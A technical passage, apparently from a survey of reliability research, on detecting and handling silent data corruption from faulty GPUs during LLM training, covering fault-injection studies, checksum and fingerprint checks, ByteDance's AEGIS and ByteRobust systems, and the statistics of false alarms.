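Measuring the errors also changed how often they occurred. One server rarely produced errors when the researchers compared every block, but produced them at every step when they compared only once per step, probably because frequent comparisons left its accelerators less busy. When the researchers added a checksum test to the matrix multiplications, it regularly flagged only one of the 15 servers. The test may have missed small errors because its threshold allowed for worst-case rounding, and some of the defects may have been outside the matrix units.

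Amazon researchers later trained a smaller model on 12 faulty servers and found that the faults did more damage when training was already less stable. With a moderate learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, the worst server's final loss was 0.17% above the healthy server's. With a learning rate ten times as high, training diverged on one server, and five had clearly worse results. Starting from a healthy copy saved at step 2,000 reduced the gap at the high learning rate to at most 0.05%, so training was most vulnerable in its early steps.

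### Injecting faults into healthy GPUs

Faulty servers are scarce, and researchers cannot choose where their errors occur. For *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) therefore created errors on a healthy GPU. Their tool flips chosen bits in an input to a matrix instruction just before it runs and restores them afterwards, so the error affects only that calculation.

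The first experiment tested each bit on a model with 60 million parameters, injecting errors in about one in ten steps. Only errors in exponent bits made a measurable difference. Flipping the fourth- or fifth-lowest exponent bit, which changes a value by a factor of 256 or 65,536, raised the final loss, and flipping any of the three highest led to NaN.

Errors in the forward pass mostly caused brief spikes, but errors in the backward pass did more harm because they go straight into the weight updates. The gradient norm, normally about 2 for this model, jumped to between 10² and 10¹⁹ in some runs and to infinity in others.

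The damage depended heavily on how often faults occurred. Without faults, the loss after 1,000 steps was 4.30. One kind of backward-pass fault raised it to 7.38 when it occurred at every step and to 4.77 when it occurred at one step in ten. At one step in a hundred the loss was 4.33, and at one in a thousand there was no measurable damage.

Tyagi and colleagues studied permanent defects instead. They simulated faults in the design of NVIDIA's H100, collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output, and replayed them while training two GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters. Each of the 7,664 runs used 16 GPUs, one of which had a simulated defect that caused an error with a fixed probability at each step.

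Some runs had brief loss spikes and recovered. In others, spikes came so often that the loss kept rising. Some never produced a NaN but ended with a higher loss than normal, and in others the loss looked normal while the weights drifted. Depending on model and number format, 57–76% of runs ended with a perplexity within 1% of normal, which is about how much fault-free runs vary. Errors in up to 1% of steps did not measurably change perplexity, but errors in 5% or more did.

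The number format changed the type of damage. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Finished with changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because the perplexities of its completed runs varied least. That ranking excludes crashed runs, and ranking the formats by their share of unharmed runs reverses the order. An operator might still prefer FP8's pattern of failure because crashes are easy to notice.

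The two injection studies differ on how harmful errors in the forward pass are. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the forward pass and in the gradients passed between layers were among the most harmful. Errors in the weight gradients did little harm, partly because averaging across 16 GPUs diluted them. Altenbernd and colleagues corrupted a smaller part of each calculation and used only one GPU, so their gradient errors weren't diluted. Neither result justifies leaving the forward pass unchecked.

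### Tests for NaN and infinity

The simplest monitor checks whether the loss is finite and skips the weight update if it isn't. In experiments by Tyagi and colleagues, this turned many float16 crashes into brief spikes followed by recovery. It was less effective against corruption that stayed finite. Without the check, some float16 runs finished with a perplexity about 600% above normal, and a few extreme cases remained with the check on.

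The NaN check can also hinder training. Training software often multiplies the loss by a large factor, called the loss scale, so that small gradients don't round to zero. When it finds a NaN, it skips the update and halves the loss scale. If a defective GPU causes frequent NaNs, the job skips many updates and the loss scale falls sharply, so the model learns very little.

Skipping a bad step also leaves the faulty chip in use. When the Amazon researchers trained a wider model on one of their 12 faulty servers, the run eventually produced NaNs. They repeated the run and skipped every step that contained a NaN, but training diverged after about 1,500 steps. The server had also been producing very large finite gradients, which the check for NaNs didn't catch.

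NaN and infinity are also rare among corrupted values, at about 1% in the simulations by Tung and colleagues.

### Spikes in the loss and the gradient norm

A monitor can also raise an alarm when the loss or the gradient norm jumps. Both sometimes jump in healthy training, for example after an unusual batch of text, so a spike alone doesn't show the hardware is at fault. Altenbernd and colleagues found the attention scores more informative. The scores normally change smoothly from step to step, but some injected errors raised the largest score to between 3 × 10³ and 3 × 10²⁰.

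Small errors may not cause a spike at all. If g is the correct gradient and g′ the corrupted one, the triangle inequality gives

| ‖g′‖ − ‖g‖ | ≤ ‖g′ − g‖.

On the worst of Amazon's 15 servers, the right-hand side was 5.1% of ‖g‖, so corruption changed the norm by at most 5.1%. A change that small is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between steps, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch it would go off constantly.

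Training software hides some of the effects of large errors. Most jobs clip the gradient g. If its norm ‖g‖ exceeds a limit τ, the software multiplies the whole gradient by τ/‖g‖. Suppose τ is 1, the correct gradient has a norm of 2, and an error sets one element to 1,000,000. Clipping then divides every element by about a million. The wrong element shrinks to about 1, but the correct part of the gradient shrinks to a norm of about 0.000002, so the batch contributes almost nothing useful.

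An even larger error can make clipping set the whole gradient to zero. Computing the norm involves squaring each element, and float32 can't store numbers above about 3.4 × 10^38. A single element larger than about 1.8 × 10^19 therefore makes the norm infinite, even though the element itself is finite. Clipping then multiplies every gradient by τ/∞, which is 0. The optimizer continues on momentum, its running average of past gradients, and the job discards that step's work from every GPU. A monitor that reads only the clipped gradient would get a small, finite number, so it has to read the norm before clipping.

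Clipping still does more good than harm. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned it off, one corrupted gradient stopped training permanently.

On their 12 faulty servers, the Amazon researchers tried limiting each element of the gradient separately instead of scaling the whole gradient. A fixed limit strict enough to prevent divergence also raised the healthy server's loss from 2.61 to 2.67. Limits based on each weight's own history did less harm to healthy training, but none of the limits stopped the NaNs in the wider model.

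### Measuring the weight update

Gradients affect the model only through the optimizer, so Altenbernd and colleagues monitor the update that the optimizer makes. The usual optimizer, AdamW, keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and another, v, of its square. Apart from a small term that doesn't depend on the gradient, it changes the weight by

U = ηm / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The monitor computes the root mean square of U for each group of weights and takes the largest result, R. It raises an alarm at step t if

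|R_t − R_(t−1)| > μ / (α√ΔG).

Here μ is the average change in R during the early steps, ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm since the previous step, and α sets the sensitivity. With their chosen α of 0.05, a rise of 1 in the norm puts the threshold at 20μ, and a rise of 100 lowers it to 2μ. An infinite or NaN norm also triggers an alarm.

After an alarm, the system repeats the latest step. A natural jump will recur on healthy hardware, but one caused by an intermittent error probably won't.

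They tested the rule on models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, for 10,000 steps each. Faults began about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps. Without the rule, the faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, from 3.25 to 3.37 and from 3.26 to 3.34, respectively, and each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. With the rule, all three models returned to their fault-free loss. Monitoring added about 1% to training time and caused no false alarms in fault-free runs.

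These results probably overstate how well the rule would do in practice, because the injected faults were among the most harmful. They affected only the two most sensitive calculations in the backward pass and flipped only the fifth or sixth exponent bit. Altenbernd and colleagues also turned the faults off while repeating a step. The rule also can't trigger an alarm when the gradient norm falls or stays the same, even if the update changes a lot, because ΔG is then 0 and the threshold becomes infinite.

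### Errors that hardly move the loss

A monitor that watches for spikes can catch harmful errors only if they cause spikes. Xia and colleagues tested whether harmful errors do, using two language models with 135 and 124 million parameters. In 1% of steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 values on one worker (a GPU with its own copy of the model). They recorded the largest gap between the faulty and fault-free loss at any step, and the gap at the end.

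Errors in attention's value vectors and in the feed-forward blocks caused the largest immediate gaps, but these faded as training continued. Errors in the queries and keys caused only modest gaps at first but the largest ones by the end. With these errors, the attention weights still add up to 1, so the attention output stays at a normal size even though it combines information from the wrong positions, and the model then learns from that output. The pattern held at another layer, at a lower fault rate, and with a different number of corrupted values.

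TrainSDC, which Xia and colleagues built on these findings, has three protections. One repeats the calculation of queries and keys, as described in the previous section. It covers the whole path up to attention, including normalisation and the step that encodes each word's position.

Elsewhere in the forward pass, TrainSDC watches the size of the signal. Attention and feed-forward blocks each add their result to their input, an arrangement called a residual connection. The residual gain is

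log(RMS of the output) − log(RMS of the input),

where RMS is the root mean square. All workers have the same weights, so their gains should be similar. If the RMS typically rises from 10 to 10.5, the gain is 0.05. A worker where it rises from 10 to 14 has a gain of 0.34, which is 0.29 above the median of the others. TrainSDC compares this difference with recent history, using the score described in the first section. For an alarm, the highest score must also be at least 1.5 times the second highest. An alarm makes the system repeat the step before it updates the weights.

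For the backward pass, TrainSDC reduces the damage from errors instead of detecting them. As the first section explained, flipping exponent bit j multiplies a number by 2^(2^j) if the bit is 0 and divides it by that factor if the bit is 1. Shrinking one gradient does little harm, so a flip is safer when the exponent bit is already 1. TrainSDC therefore multiplies the loss by 2^15, which multiplies every gradient by 2^15 and adds 15 to its exponent field, then divides the gradients by 2^15 before the update.

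A gradient of 2^−20, for instance, has the exponent field 107, or 01101011 in binary. Bit 4 is 0, so flipping it multiplies the gradient by 2^16, or 65,536. After scaling, the field is 122, or 01111010, so bit 4 is 1 and the same flip divides the gradient by 65,536.

But the top bit is still 0, and flipping it multiplies the number by 2^128. That bit becomes 1 only if the scaled gradient is at least 2, which means the original must be at least 2^−14, or about 0.00006. Smaller gradients remain exposed to the worst flip. A larger scaling factor would protect more of them but would push the largest gradients towards infinity. Xia and colleagues chose the exponent 15 based on the distribution of gradients in fault-free steps. In saved copies of another model, Pythia-1B, 15 remained a good choice for 74,000 steps, after which 13 was better.

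They compared TrainSDC with other methods on two models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B. The table gives their results for Llama.

| Method | Added training time | Rise in perplexity, 10 wrong values per fault | Rise in perplexity, 100,000 wrong values per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | None | 4.04 | Training diverged |
| Loss-spike test | About 0% | 4.03 | 27.6 |
| NaN and infinity test | About 0% | 4.04 | 28.6 |
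| ATTNChecker | 7.65% | 4.07 | 25.4 |
| LLMFT's learned detector | 13.5% | 3.86 | 22.2 |
| Update-size rule | 12.1% | 2.49 | 1.25 |
| TrainSDC | 1.65% | About 0 | 0.17 |

With ten wrong values per fault, the loss-spike and NaN tests prevented almost none of the damage. The update-size rule from Altenbernd and colleagues did better when each fault corrupted 100,000 values than when it corrupted ten, presumably because larger faults are easier to detect. Detection triggers a repeat that removes the error. The main weakness of monitoring summary signals is that a small error can go undetected and still affect the model.

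TrainSDC's alarms have the same weakness. They caught every error on the path that the system computes twice, but only 67% of all forward-pass faults. They caught 42% of faults with ten wrong values and 82% of those with 100,000. Many of the missed faults were in the attention scores and weights, which are computed just after the queries and keys. The alarms raised only one false alert in 1,628 fault-free steps.

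With ten wrong values per fault, checking queries and keys alone reduced the rise in perplexity only from 4.04 to 4.00, while gradient scaling alone reduced it to 0.07, so most of the damage in this test came from the backward pass. With 100,000 wrong values, gradient scaling alone failed and the complete system was necessary.

The comparison is encouraging, but TrainSDC's designers ran it themselves, and their version of the update-size rule added 12.1% to training time, compared with about 1% in the original experiments. TrainSDC added 6.76% on Qwen. Both models are also small, and each test run had 813 faults in 814 steps on six GPUs.

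Hidden corruption isn't always harmful. On Amazon's 15 servers, most of the models trained through unnoticed errors were as accurate as normal, and one that failed completely had an obvious loss spike. Tyagi and colleagues are more pessimistic because some of their models with near-normal perplexity did worse on language tests. The results don't directly conflict, since Amazon measured accuracy only after fine-tuning and Tyagi and colleagues trained their models from scratch. A smooth loss curve is not enough to show that a run was free of corruption.

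### How realistic the injected faults are

The TrainSDC experiments treat faults as transient, but in the incidents that Lei and colleagues caught at ByteDance, the same devices kept causing errors. Repeating a step usually corrects an intermittent error but leaves the faulty GPU in the job, so the system also needs to count alarms for each device.

Real errors occur at irregular times. *SDCs in the Wild* describes ten training runs that ByteDance's engineers started from the same saved copy on the same cluster. The loss spiked in the first two runs but not in the next two. Spikes returned in later runs, but at different steps. Altenbernd and colleagues use faults that last several steps, which is closer to this pattern than a single bit flip. Tyagi and colleagues model recurring defects but give each a constant probability of causing an error, whereas errors on Amazon's servers came in bursts.

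The errors often differ in size too. Some injected faults raised the gradient norm by many orders of magnitude. On Amazon's 15 servers, the gradient error never exceeded 5.1% when the researchers reset the weights after every step. However, one of the 12 servers in the later study did produce very large gradients. Individual values on the 15 servers could still be wrong by huge factors, in one case more than a trillion. Such a large relative error can have little effect if the correct value is close to zero.

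Injection studies are therefore most useful for showing how an error spreads and which signals it changes. They are less reliable for estimating how many real errors a monitor would catch, because injected faults are often larger and more frequent than those on real hardware. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* describes a test that supplements summary signals by finding faulty servers that don't produce NaNs. The test runs the same deterministic training job on individual servers and compares the saved models, which should be identical.

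## A production system: ByteDance's checks over 35 million GPU-hours

Few companies publish much about how they check the arithmetic in their training runs. *Gemini 2.5* covers Google's replays in a few sentences. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, is equally brief about the company's checks for silent corruption, which run when the chips would otherwise be idle. ByteDance has published far more. Lei and colleagues describe its system, AEGIS, which combines checksums, fingerprints and replays, and report what it found in 35 million GPU-hours of real training, equivalent to running 10,000 GPUs continuously for about 146 days.

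An earlier ByteDance system, described in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), looked for silent corruption mainly after something had visibly gone wrong, such as a NaN value or a fivefold jump in the loss or gradient norm. AEGIS checks the calculations themselves, whether or not training appears normal.

### Sensing first, confirming later

AEGIS splits each check into two stages. First, a sensor runs as part of the training calculation and performs a test that takes little compute, such as comparing two sums. If the result looks suspicious, the sensor saves the data needed for further examination and adds a task to a queue. A verifier processes the queue later and confirms corruption only if two executions of the same calculation give different bits, so training must be deterministic.

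The verifier mostly runs when the GPU would otherwise be idle. Large training jobs often put different layers of the model on different GPUs, which pass their results along in sequence, so a GPU regularly has to wait for the one before or after it. If these gaps are too short for all the queued tasks, AEGIS also uses a small fixed amount of time at the end of each training step.

For most multiplications C = AB, AEGIS saves only the row of A with the largest checksum gap and the matching row of C, because keeping whole matrices for a later replay would use too much memory. The other input, B, holds the model's weights, which stay in the GPU's memory anyway. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in bfloat16, a row takes 8 kilobytes and a whole matrix takes 34 megabytes. Recomputing one row takes 1/4,096 of the arithmetic of the full multiplication.

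The multiplication that produces the weights' gradients needs a different method because both of its inputs are temporary. For this multiplication, C = AB, AEGIS computes row and column checksums and saves one row of A, one column of B and the entry of C they produce.

### Checksums before rounding

The first sensor is the checksum test described earlier, which compares two versions of each row sum. AEGIS computes the checksum from the float32 totals inside the GPU's matrix units, before they are rounded to bfloat16 and lose most of their precision.

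To measure the benefit, Lei and colleagues recorded the normal gap between the two sums over 500 fault-free training steps. They then added errors to randomly chosen values, setting the size of each error in units of the operation's median float32 gap.

| Error size, as a multiple of the median float32 gap | Detected with bfloat16 checksums | Detected with float32 checksums |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 80% |
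| 1 | 0% | 98% |
| 10 | 19% | 100% |
| 100 | 62% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

An error had to be about 10,000 times larger to be detected reliably with bfloat16 checksums than with float32 checksums. Gao and colleagues had estimated a factor of about 1,000. In production, all of ByteDance's confirmed checksum detections came from float32 sums.

The first row of the table is puzzling, because an error a tenth the size of ordinary rounding error shouldn't stand out. Perhaps the threshold was low enough that AEGIS also replayed many healthy results. A replay compares exact bits, so it would expose even a tiny error, and some of the sensitivity in the table would then come from the replays rather than the checksums.

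### A sum rule for attention

The second sensor relies on the fact that softmax gives each query weights that add up to 1. Let P be the table of these weights, with one row per query, so that the output of attention is O = PV. In the backward pass, the GPU receives dO, the gradient for the output, and computes the gradient for the values as

dV = PᵀdO.

Let 1 be a column of ones. Every row of P adds up to 1, so P1 = 1. The column sums of dV are therefore

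1ᵀdV = 1ᵀPᵀdO = (P1)ᵀdO = 1ᵀdO,

which are the column sums of dO. In other words, each query divides its gradient among the values in proportion to its weights, so the total stays the same.

For example, suppose P = [[1, 0], [0.25, 0.75]] and dO is the single column (2, 4). Then the first entry of dV is 1 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 3 and the second is 0 × 2 + 0.75 × 4 = 3. The entries of dV add up to 6, as do those of dO. If an error changes the weight 0.25 to 0.5, dV becomes (4, 3), which adds up to 7, and the sensor detects the mismatch.

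The rule covers more than this one multiplication because FlashAttention, a widely used fused attention program, saves memory by discarding P after the forward pass. In its place, it keeps only L for each row, the logarithm of the total that softmax divides by. In the backward pass, it recomputes each score s and gets the weight as e^(s − L). If an error in the forward pass makes L too high by 0.01, the recomputed weights add up to about 0.99 and the sums no longer match. An error in a recomputed score also breaks the rule.

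The rule misses errors that affect both passes in the same way. If a query vector is already wrong when attention begins, both passes compute the same wrong scores, L is consistent with them, and each row of weights still adds up to 1. This gap matters because Xia and colleagues found that errors in queries and keys had the most lasting effects of any in the forward pass. AEGIS has to catch these errors earlier, when it checks the calculations that produce the queries and keys. The rule also does not cover the forward multiplication of P by V or the gradients for the queries and keys.

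Confirming an alarm from this sensor takes a lot of computation, because the verifier would have to rerun the entire backward program for attention. It would also have to keep several of the program's inputs until the rerun.

### Fingerprints of work that training repeats

Like SpareTrain, AEGIS uses the recomputation in activation checkpointing as a second run. It compares a fingerprint of the original result with one of the recomputed result, and does the same for the attention scores that FlashAttention recomputes. These comparisons also cover the normalisation steps, which checksums don't.

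Where training recomputes a chain of operations, AEGIS checks only the last one. This can miss an earlier error, because a later operation can round a small error away or multiply it by zero. Lei and colleagues' claim that an error anywhere in the chain will inevitably change the final result is therefore too strong. Even when the final fingerprints match, the backward pass may still use the wrong intermediate value to calculate gradients.

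The fingerprint itself can also miss errors. AEGIS combines the bits of all the values with exclusive-or, so two flips in the same bit position cancel. For instance, 101 and 110 combine to 011. If the last bit of each flips, they become 100 and 111, which also combine to 011. Random errors in many values are unlikely to cancel in every bit position, but a defective GPU may repeat the same error at regular intervals. Exclusive-or also gives the same result if the right values are in the wrong order. Xia and colleagues reduce this risk with a second fingerprint that mixes each value with its position.

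### Choosing what to replay

*Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) reports that methods for checking bfloat16 multiplication differ mainly in how they set the error threshold. AEGIS adjusts its threshold during training. The rounding gap depends on the size of the numbers in the model, which changes slowly. When a gap exceeds the threshold, AEGIS queues a replay and raises the threshold, for example by doubling it. After a period without alarms, it lowers the threshold back towards a baseline.

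A threshold that is too low therefore causes extra replays but no false reports. Ten alarms in quick succession could raise the threshold about a thousandfold, and a threshold that is too high is harder to notice. This matters little if the first replay confirms an error. But if the replay repeats the error exactly, AEGIS treats the gap as rounding, and the higher threshold may hide the GPU's later errors.

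In production, AEGIS also saves time by applying checksums to only a random sample of calculations, which brings the total overhead down to 0.86%. In tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, with models of 70 billion and 268 billion parameters, checking every covered operation added about 1.6% to training time with row checksums alone and 2.35% with both row and column checksums.

Sampling mostly delays the detection of a defective GPU, provided the GPU keeps making errors in operations that AEGIS covers. At a 10% sampling rate, AEGIS has about a 90% chance of sampling at least one of 22 independent errors, but by then most of those errors have already affected training.

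AEGIS has a separate warning system for gaps that sampling or the threshold would leave unconfirmed. At the end of each step, it compares the checksum gaps of GPUs that did the same operation on different data. A gap that exceeds the group's 90th percentile by a huge factor, such as a million, triggers a warning without a replay.

The deployment produced 21 such warnings. Eleven came from GPUs whose faults engineers could reproduce. Six came from a single GPU over a month, but offline tests couldn't reproduce a fault on it. Three came from different GPUs early in training, when unusual values are common, and Lei and colleagues leave the last one unexplained. At least three of the 21 were probably false alarms, so a warning is a good reason to investigate a GPU but not enough to conclude that it's faulty.

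### Eighteen incidents on thirteen GPUs

AEGIS identified 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 GPUs. Fingerprints found 12 of them, while checksums and the related warnings found six. Fingerprints covered more kinds of operation, and ByteDance ran the checksums only sparingly, so these counts don't show that fingerprints are the better method.

Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure, so the older system's triggers would probably have missed most of the other 15.

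AEGIS's small percentage overhead adds up to a lot of computing. If the overhead was 0.86% throughout, AEGIS used about 300,000 GPU-hours, or 23,000 for each faulty GPU it found. For a job on 10,000 GPUs, 23,000 GPU-hours is 2.3 hours of training. Finding a faulty GPU by other means can take longer. In one case Wan and colleagues describe, engineers needed more than eight hours of offline stress testing. AEGIS is therefore worth running if a typical undetected fault would hold up a large job for a few hours or spoil a comparable amount of training. That is plausible but hard to verify for the 15 incidents without visible effects, since Amazon's experiments on faulty servers showed that many silent errors do no measurable harm.

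Thirteen of the incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the decline to the removal of faulty GPUs. That makes sense, but with only 18 incidents, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time even if the rate had stayed constant. Some GPUs also caused more than one incident, which makes an uneven split more likely.

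ByteDance has to keep running the checks even after it removes defective GPUs, because new faults will continue to appear. *SDCs in the Wild*, the companion study of 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance, found that only a quarter of the faults showed up in tests before deployment, and about 40% emerged around a year after the GPUs entered service.

### A faulty matrix unit and a flipped bit

AEGIS detected errors in one GPU's matrix multiplication. Engineers repeated the calculation and compared its 768 × 2,048 output with the correct result. As in the simulations by Tung and colleagues, the errors recurred at regular intervals, here along both rows and columns and mostly in groups of four neighbouring values.

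The pattern suggested that one part of the chip was responsible. The engineers added an instruction that recorded which execution unit had computed each wrong value, and it was always unit 94. Its matrix circuits gave wrong results for inputs that its vector circuits processed correctly. The vendor's diagnostics did not find this fault.

In the other case, the GPU saved a float32 number during the forward pass and read it back in the backward pass with one bit changed. The recomputed result therefore had a different fingerprint. The paper prints both bit patterns with only 31 digits. If the missing digit is the last, the flip hit the lowest exponent bit and doubled the number from about −0.92 to −1.83. A test for NaN or extreme numbers would flag neither value.

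The GPU's error-correcting code (ECC) should have repaired a single flipped bit, but it reported nothing. Lei and colleagues suspect that the ECC failed. The bit may instead have flipped just outside the protected memory, before the hardware computed the check bits or after it verified them. *SDCs in the Wild* rules out ECC-protected memory as a source of the corruption it covers, so this kind of error is probably rare. The case is still a good reason to use fingerprints, which can detect a wrong value wherever it arose between the two calculations.

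### The test on eight faulty machines

Lei and colleagues also compared AEGIS with the vendor's diagnostics on eight machines that had produced silent errors before. Three had faults in attention, three in matrix multiplication, one in normalisation and one in memory. They ran a training job ten times on each machine. AEGIS detected all eight faults, although no single sensor detected them all. The vendor's diagnostics took hours and found two of the faults.

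Two out of eight is far below the 70% that Wan and colleagues had reported for NVIDIA's diagnostics at the same company. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because diagnostics with a 70% chance of finding each of these faults would find two or fewer only about 1% of the time.

The choice of machines explains the gap better. They had all passed strict stress tests before joining the training cluster, so, as Lei and colleagues acknowledge, testing them with similar tools was bound to give a low figure.

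The same choice favours AEGIS, which the paper doesn't discuss. The eight machines had already shown silent errors in a cluster that AEGIS was monitoring, and AEGIS had presumably caught most of those errors, so a machine with a fault it couldn't detect was much less likely to be in the test. Running training ten times on each machine also gave intermittent faults several chances to appear. The result shows that AEGIS can find the same faults again, which is useful when errors are so irregular, but it is weak evidence of how many faults AEGIS misses.

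The 70% figure is no more reliable, because Wan and colleagues don't give its sample size or method. *SDCs in the Wild* reports 30% coverage for vendor hardware tools on GPUs that ByteDance had confirmed as defective. These percentages come from different groups of GPUs, and none is a reliable estimate for faulty GPUs in general.

### Lasting faults with occasional errors

All 18 incidents that AEGIS detected were reproducible on the same GPU, which points to lasting defects. With so few incidents, transient errors could still make up as much as 15% of the errors AEGIS can detect.

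The errors eventually recurred, but the time between errors on a GPU ranged from seconds to days. Lei and colleagues estimated an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the faulty matrix multiplication that they repeated 920,000 times. This rate must be per output value, because at that rate per multiplication they would have expected no errors.

A faulty GPU can pass tests after a reboot, so an operator who relies on those tests may return it to service. The vendor's diagnostics found a memory fault on one GPU, but after a reboot it passed every offline test. A month later, AEGIS detected another error on it, and the diagnostics reported the same memory fault.

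No incident recurred on every run, but AEGIS has difficulty confirming errors that recur every time. Its fingerprints miss errors that repeat identically on the same GPU, as explained in the section on running calculations twice. Its checksums can detect such an error because they compare two different ways of calculating a sum. But the verifier then replays the calculation on the suspect GPU, and if the GPU repeats the wrong result, the bits match and AEGIS dismisses the alarm.

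The replay might still succeed if it uses other circuits. On the GPU with the faulty unit 94, for example, any other unit would have returned the correct value. Outlier warnings don't need a replay, but only enormous gaps trigger them.

Some errors at ByteDance recur every time. The diagnosis system in *SDCs in the Wild* found some of them by comparing results from different GPUs.

### Missed errors and a software bug

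To look for errors that AEGIS had missed, Lei and colleagues periodically repeated deterministic training jobs and investigated unexpected crashes and NaN values. They found one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred outside the main stack of layers, where AEGIS has no sensors.

Counting this GPU, AEGIS found 13 of 14 known cases, or 93%. This is an upper estimate of its coverage, because the other methods also miss errors. A repeated job can easily pass on a GPU that produces an error only once every few days, and a silent error causes no crash to investigate.

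The sensors also don't cover simple operations that work on one value at a time, which make up much of an optimizer's work. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-model company Poolside, describes a check that could cover them. Poolside periodically computes a fingerprint of the weights in every copy of the model, since all copies should be identical. The check helped identify a machine whose errors had pushed the gradient norm up to about a million. The same machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier training runs.

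Comparing weights can't replace AEGIS's sensors, however. If a GPU computes a wrong gradient before the averaging step, every copy receives the same wrong average and the weights still match. The comparison can detect errors that occur after that step, when each copy applies its own update.

Lei and colleagues saw no corruption from communication between GPUs and suggest that the error checks on links prevent it. That is plausible, but AEGIS's sensors check calculations on individual GPUs and wouldn't directly detect a value that changed in transit between them.

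The checks can affect the errors they are meant to find. In *SDCs in the Wild*, two defective GPUs produced errors less often under heavy monitoring, probably because it changed the timing of their work. AEGIS adds much less work, so the effect should be smaller, but a very timing-sensitive fault could still behave differently while a sensor is running.

One mismatch came from a software error rather than faulty hardware. ByteDance's training software had read invalid input data, which made a GPU program write outside its assigned memory. The write changed a value between the original calculation and the recomputation, so the fingerprints didn't match. Poolside found several software bugs in a similar way, including one that left a single copy of the model with optimizer settings in 64-bit precision while the others used 32-bit.

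Finding such bugs is a useful side effect, since they can damage a model just as a faulty chip can. But because bugs can also cause mismatches, a confirmed mismatch doesn't prove that the GPU is faulty. Engineers first need to check whether healthy GPUs running the same software and data produce the same mismatch.

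## Acting on an alarm: confirming, isolating, rolling back and reporting

Suppose 10,000 GPUs each run 1,000 checks in a training step that lasts ten seconds. A day has 8,640 such steps, so the job runs

10,000 × 1,000 × 8,640 ≈ 8.6 × 10^10 checks per day.

To keep false alarms to one a day, each check needs a false-alarm rate of about 1.2 × 10^−11. Testing can hardly establish such a low rate in advance. V-ABFT's checksums raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials, but that result is compatible with a rate more than two million times as high.

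At the rate ByteDance measured, 10,000 GPUs have about 0.12 incidents of silent corruption a day. With even one false alarm a day, only one alarm in nine would be real. An operator who stopped the job and removed a machine after each alarm would mostly be removing healthy machines.

A second test solves this problem with little overhead. If the first check has a false-alarm rate of one in a million, it raises about 86,400 false alarms a day, or ten per step across the cluster. If the second test wrongly confirms one in a million of those, the operator gets a false report about every 12 days.

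Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the tests fail for different reasons. A checksum gap caused by rounding will be the same when the GPU repeats the calculation, so repeating the checksum test adds nothing. AEGIS instead confirms its alarms by checking that two deterministic runs match exactly, which rounding doesn't affect. The second test should also use the output that triggered the alarm, as AEGIS does, because a stress test runs new calculations and can detect a fault only if the chip makes another error.

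A correct measurement can still lead engineers to the wrong cause. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes a firmware update that stopped automatically because too many machines in one zone had failed to reboot cleanly. Those machines had already been stuck for hours with a known hardware problem, and the reboot only made it visible. The engineers changed the check to exclude machines that were unhealthy before the update. When an alarm follows a software change, engineers likewise need to compare the machine's current state with its state before the change.

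### Finding one machine among thousands

A confirmed checksum error identifies the GPU that made it, but a NaN in the loss doesn't, because by then the averaging step has spread the error to every copy of the model. The cause of a NaN may not be hardware. Wan and colleagues list four NaN incidents from a month of ByteDance's large jobs. Three came from infrastructure and one from the users' code.

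The ByteRobust system starts with the quickest remedies. If a report, such as one of a missing GPU, clearly points to one machine, the system removes that machine and restarts the job. It acts on network problems only after repeated alerts, for example two within five minutes, to give them time to clear up. For a failure with no obvious cause, it runs diagnostics, then retries the job, and then reverts recent changes to the training code.

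If the job still fails, ByteRobust replays it on small groups of machines. Each group has to be big enough to hold a complete copy of a shortened model, because testing machines one at a time would change the communication pattern that may trigger the fault. The system divides the machines into groups in two different ways and looks for the machine that is in a failing group both times.

With m machines per group and n groups, machine x belongs to group ⌊x/m⌋ in the first round and to group x mod n in the second. For example, suppose 24 machines, numbered from 0, are split into six groups of four, and machine 13 is faulty. Group 3 (machines 12, 13, 14 and 15) fails in the first round, and group 1 (machines 1, 7, 13 and 19) fails in the second. Only machine 13 is in both. The two failing groups always share exactly one machine if m is no larger than n, so two rounds are enough even for thousands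 of machines.

The method assumes that only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is usual. If machines 13 and 20 were both faulty, the method would also flag machine 14 as a suspect, because it shares a group with 13 in the first round and with 20 in the second.

The fault must also recur in both rounds. If a faulty machine makes an error in a fraction r of replays, one pass finds it with probability r², which is 25% for r = 0.5. The GPU on which Lei and colleagues trained nanoGPT went wrong in one run out of 50, so one pass would find it with a probability of only 0.04%. To have a 95% chance of catching such a machine, the system would have to repeat each round about 183 times.

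In ByteRobust, only 1.23% of failures across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs required the two-way replay. Removing a machine after a real-time check resolved 32.52%, retrying resolved 22.70%, and reverting code resolved 9.20%. These percentages match 2, 53, 37 and 15 failures out of 163, so the evidence for the replay probably comes from two cases.

NaN incidents remained the slowest to resolve, at 4,289 seconds (71 minutes) on average, compared with 10 seconds for a reported GPU memory error. On 9,600 GPUs, 71 minutes is about 11,400 GPU-hours. Using stress tests alone took 7,200 seconds and couldn't find the cause when it was a human mistake.

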